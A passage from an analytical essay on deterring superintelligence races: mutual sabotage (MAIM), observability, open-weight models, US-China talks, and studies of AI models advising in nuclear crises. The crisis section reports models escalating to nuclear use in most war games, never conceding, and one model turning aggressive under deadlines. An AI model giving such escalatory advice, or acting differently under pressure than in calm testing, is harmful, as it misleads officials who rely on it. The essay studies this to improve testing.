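| No defence cancels the damage | Doubtful, since developers can keep copies and use other sites |

Much of the difficulty with deterrence by sabotage is that states cannot easily see how far their rivals have progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can use satellites to count data centres but not to detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less money and equipment than its American rivals.

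Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of attempting a recursion in a given year. Spies detect 80 percent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without an attempt. Only about 30 percent of alarms would be real. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, and it would still miss one real attempt in five.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast AI research with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Companies hand their research over to AI gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model trained to write better software will probably get better at AI research too, even if its makers didn't intend that. Inspections would help, but he argues that a state needs a credible threat to obtain them and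 needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hidden or scattered computing would make sabotage harder. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to move training elsewhere if they lose a data centre, and Abecassis notes that developers can restart from a saved copy. He writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

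A rival might also have little time to act. If recursive self-improvement took weeks, the rival might find out too late, and a state that finished first might be able to block an attack. Governments that worry about this have a reason to strike early. Arnold describes what amounts to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with data centres in place of missiles.

A state whose AI project is sabotaged might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States left open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case nuclear deterrence would protect the American AI project that MAIM was supposed to stop.

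Erica Lonergan, writing for Perry World House, thinks states could more easily deter particular uses of military AI than its development. A government can describe a forbidden attack more clearly than it can describe a system that doesn't exist yet. In addition, most developers are private companies, whose interests may differ from those of the government receiving the threat.

### What MAIM's defenders reply

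Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on each other's projects and consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings and inspections. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They add that MAIM doesn't require the victim to identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent regardless of who causes the loss.

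They argue that threats can deter even when the red line is vague. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, and vague threats work less well when the forbidden act looks like routine software development.

They also argue that sabotage would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead, because that government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a good reply to the claim that sabotage achieves nothing. But it supports sabotage only as a way to slow a rival down, whereas the comparison with MAD suggests a stalemate.

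Their comparison with Iran also raises a problem. Years of sabotage did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the United States and Israel eventually went to war with it. If sabotage of AI projects also led to war, the target could be a nuclear-armed state.

### Would constant low-level sabotage follow?

Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments during a race to superintelligence. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, hacking or even missile strikes stop development altogether. He calls this a limited sample, and players have less to lose than real officials.

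The pattern resembles the stability-instability paradox. Fear of nuclear war would discourage missile attacks on data centres, while hacking that spoils a training run would seem safe enough to try. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes an attack easier to hide. But the easier sabotage is to hide, the less it works as a warning, because a developer who blames a software fault learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

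The pattern might not last either. The stakes of a border dispute can stay small for decades, but each year of AI progress would bring both sides closer to the outcome they fear. If secret sabotage stopped working, a government would have to choose between launching a much more dangerous attack and accepting its rival's lead.

Mazarr would rather make such attacks pointless. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and protect, disperse and duplicate their systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear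 rivalry.

Under MAIM, though, dispersing and hardening data centres should alarm a rival. The choice between resilience and MAIM depends largely on how suddenly one side could pull ahead. If progress is gradual, resilience is safer, since nobody needs to be able to stop a rival at short notice. If recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, protecting a project against attack might frighten a rival into attacking it.

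### Could wide access stop anyone from dominating?

Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, think the greater danger is that a few companies or governments will keep strong AI to themselves. In a July 2024 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power could check bad actors who had less. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that restricting strong models to a few approved owners would concentrate power dangerously. He preferred to let the many people who want to protect society use the same tools as the few who would harm it.

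Open models have other advantages. Outsiders can study them for faults, and Arnold notes that open models from Chinese firms make China's progress easier to see. Rivals that already have similar models have less reason to fear a sudden monopoly, and so less reason to sabotage each other's projects.

The argument resembles the French theory of the atom's equalising power. But a weaker AI doesn't protect its owner the way a few surviving warheads might, because a stronger AI may outwit it.

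Sharing a model doesn't equalise computing power either. A company with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies of it as a company with a thousand chips. This inequality supports Zuckerberg's argument when large institutions are restraining criminals, but weakens it when the public needs to restrain the largest institutions.

The strongest laboratories can also keep their best models private. Anthropic, for example, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for a time. A short delay might matter little while progress is steady. But if recursive self-improvement sped up research tenfold, a laboratory six months ahead of the public would have a lead equal to five years of ordinary progress.

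Hendrycks and colleagues object to wide access mainly because attackers often have the advantage, especially when they use new pathogens or target unpatched software in power stations. They propose sharing technologies that favour defenders and restricting those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. A company can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so mistakenly releasing one that favours attackers would be hard to undo.

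AI may also change whether offense or defense has the advantage. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that AI is very good at detection, monitoring and verification, and could later help states shift to building defensive weapons. That would strengthen the case for sharing defensive tools, but publishing a model that could guide an untrained person through making a virus would still be unsafe, because the few people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" could download it too.

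### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments may also use AI as an adviser in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how three models behaved as leaders of rival nuclear states. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and chance sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

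At least one side used nuclear weapons, usually tactical ones meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, a category that includes alerts and threats. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of these actions, and after only 18 percent of those that reached tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

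GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four against the other models. With a time limit, it became far more aggressive and won six games out of eight. Its choices twice led to all-out nuclear war, but both times it had picked a less severe action that the game's accident rule then escalated.

These results are weak evidence about whether nuclear threats deter real governments. The rules gave territory to whichever side took the more forceful action, and a large enough gain won the game. A player who backed down therefore lost territory, while a nuclear strike could bring victory. The 25 percent figure also needs to be compared with how often opponents backed down after conventional moves, which may have been just as rare. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested.

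The games are more useful for deciding how to test AI advisers. A model that recommends caution in a calm planning exercise may give quite different advice when told that the country will lose by midnight. Safety tests should therefore include deadlines and losing positions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the questions about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers. The contrast with Payne's games suggests that the design of a test strongly affects how warlike a model appears.

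Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, changing the order of the options. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An official who consults a model once could therefore mistake a chance answer, or an assumption about a particular country, for a considered judgement.

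### Talks and proposed limits in late 2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States and China have recently discussed AI more broadly. When President Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel could help a government find out whether a strange event was an accident before treating it as an attack.

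The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he still rejected global regulation. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. A person who approves whatever the software recommends would technically satisfy the promise.

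Enforcing a stricter agreement would be difficult. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that treaties that count and limit weapons don't suit AI, because it is a general-purpose technology. It also suspects that China, which it considers behind in important areas, would benefit from slowing everyone else down. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, support arms control but agree that the tools aren't ready. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was banned or a permitted type that looked the same. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure what an AI system might do.

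On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

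Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. An agreed limit would give governments a clearer red line than MAIM has now. But if a company could make its models more dangerous without changing their perplexity, a rival relying on that measure would not detect the increased danger.
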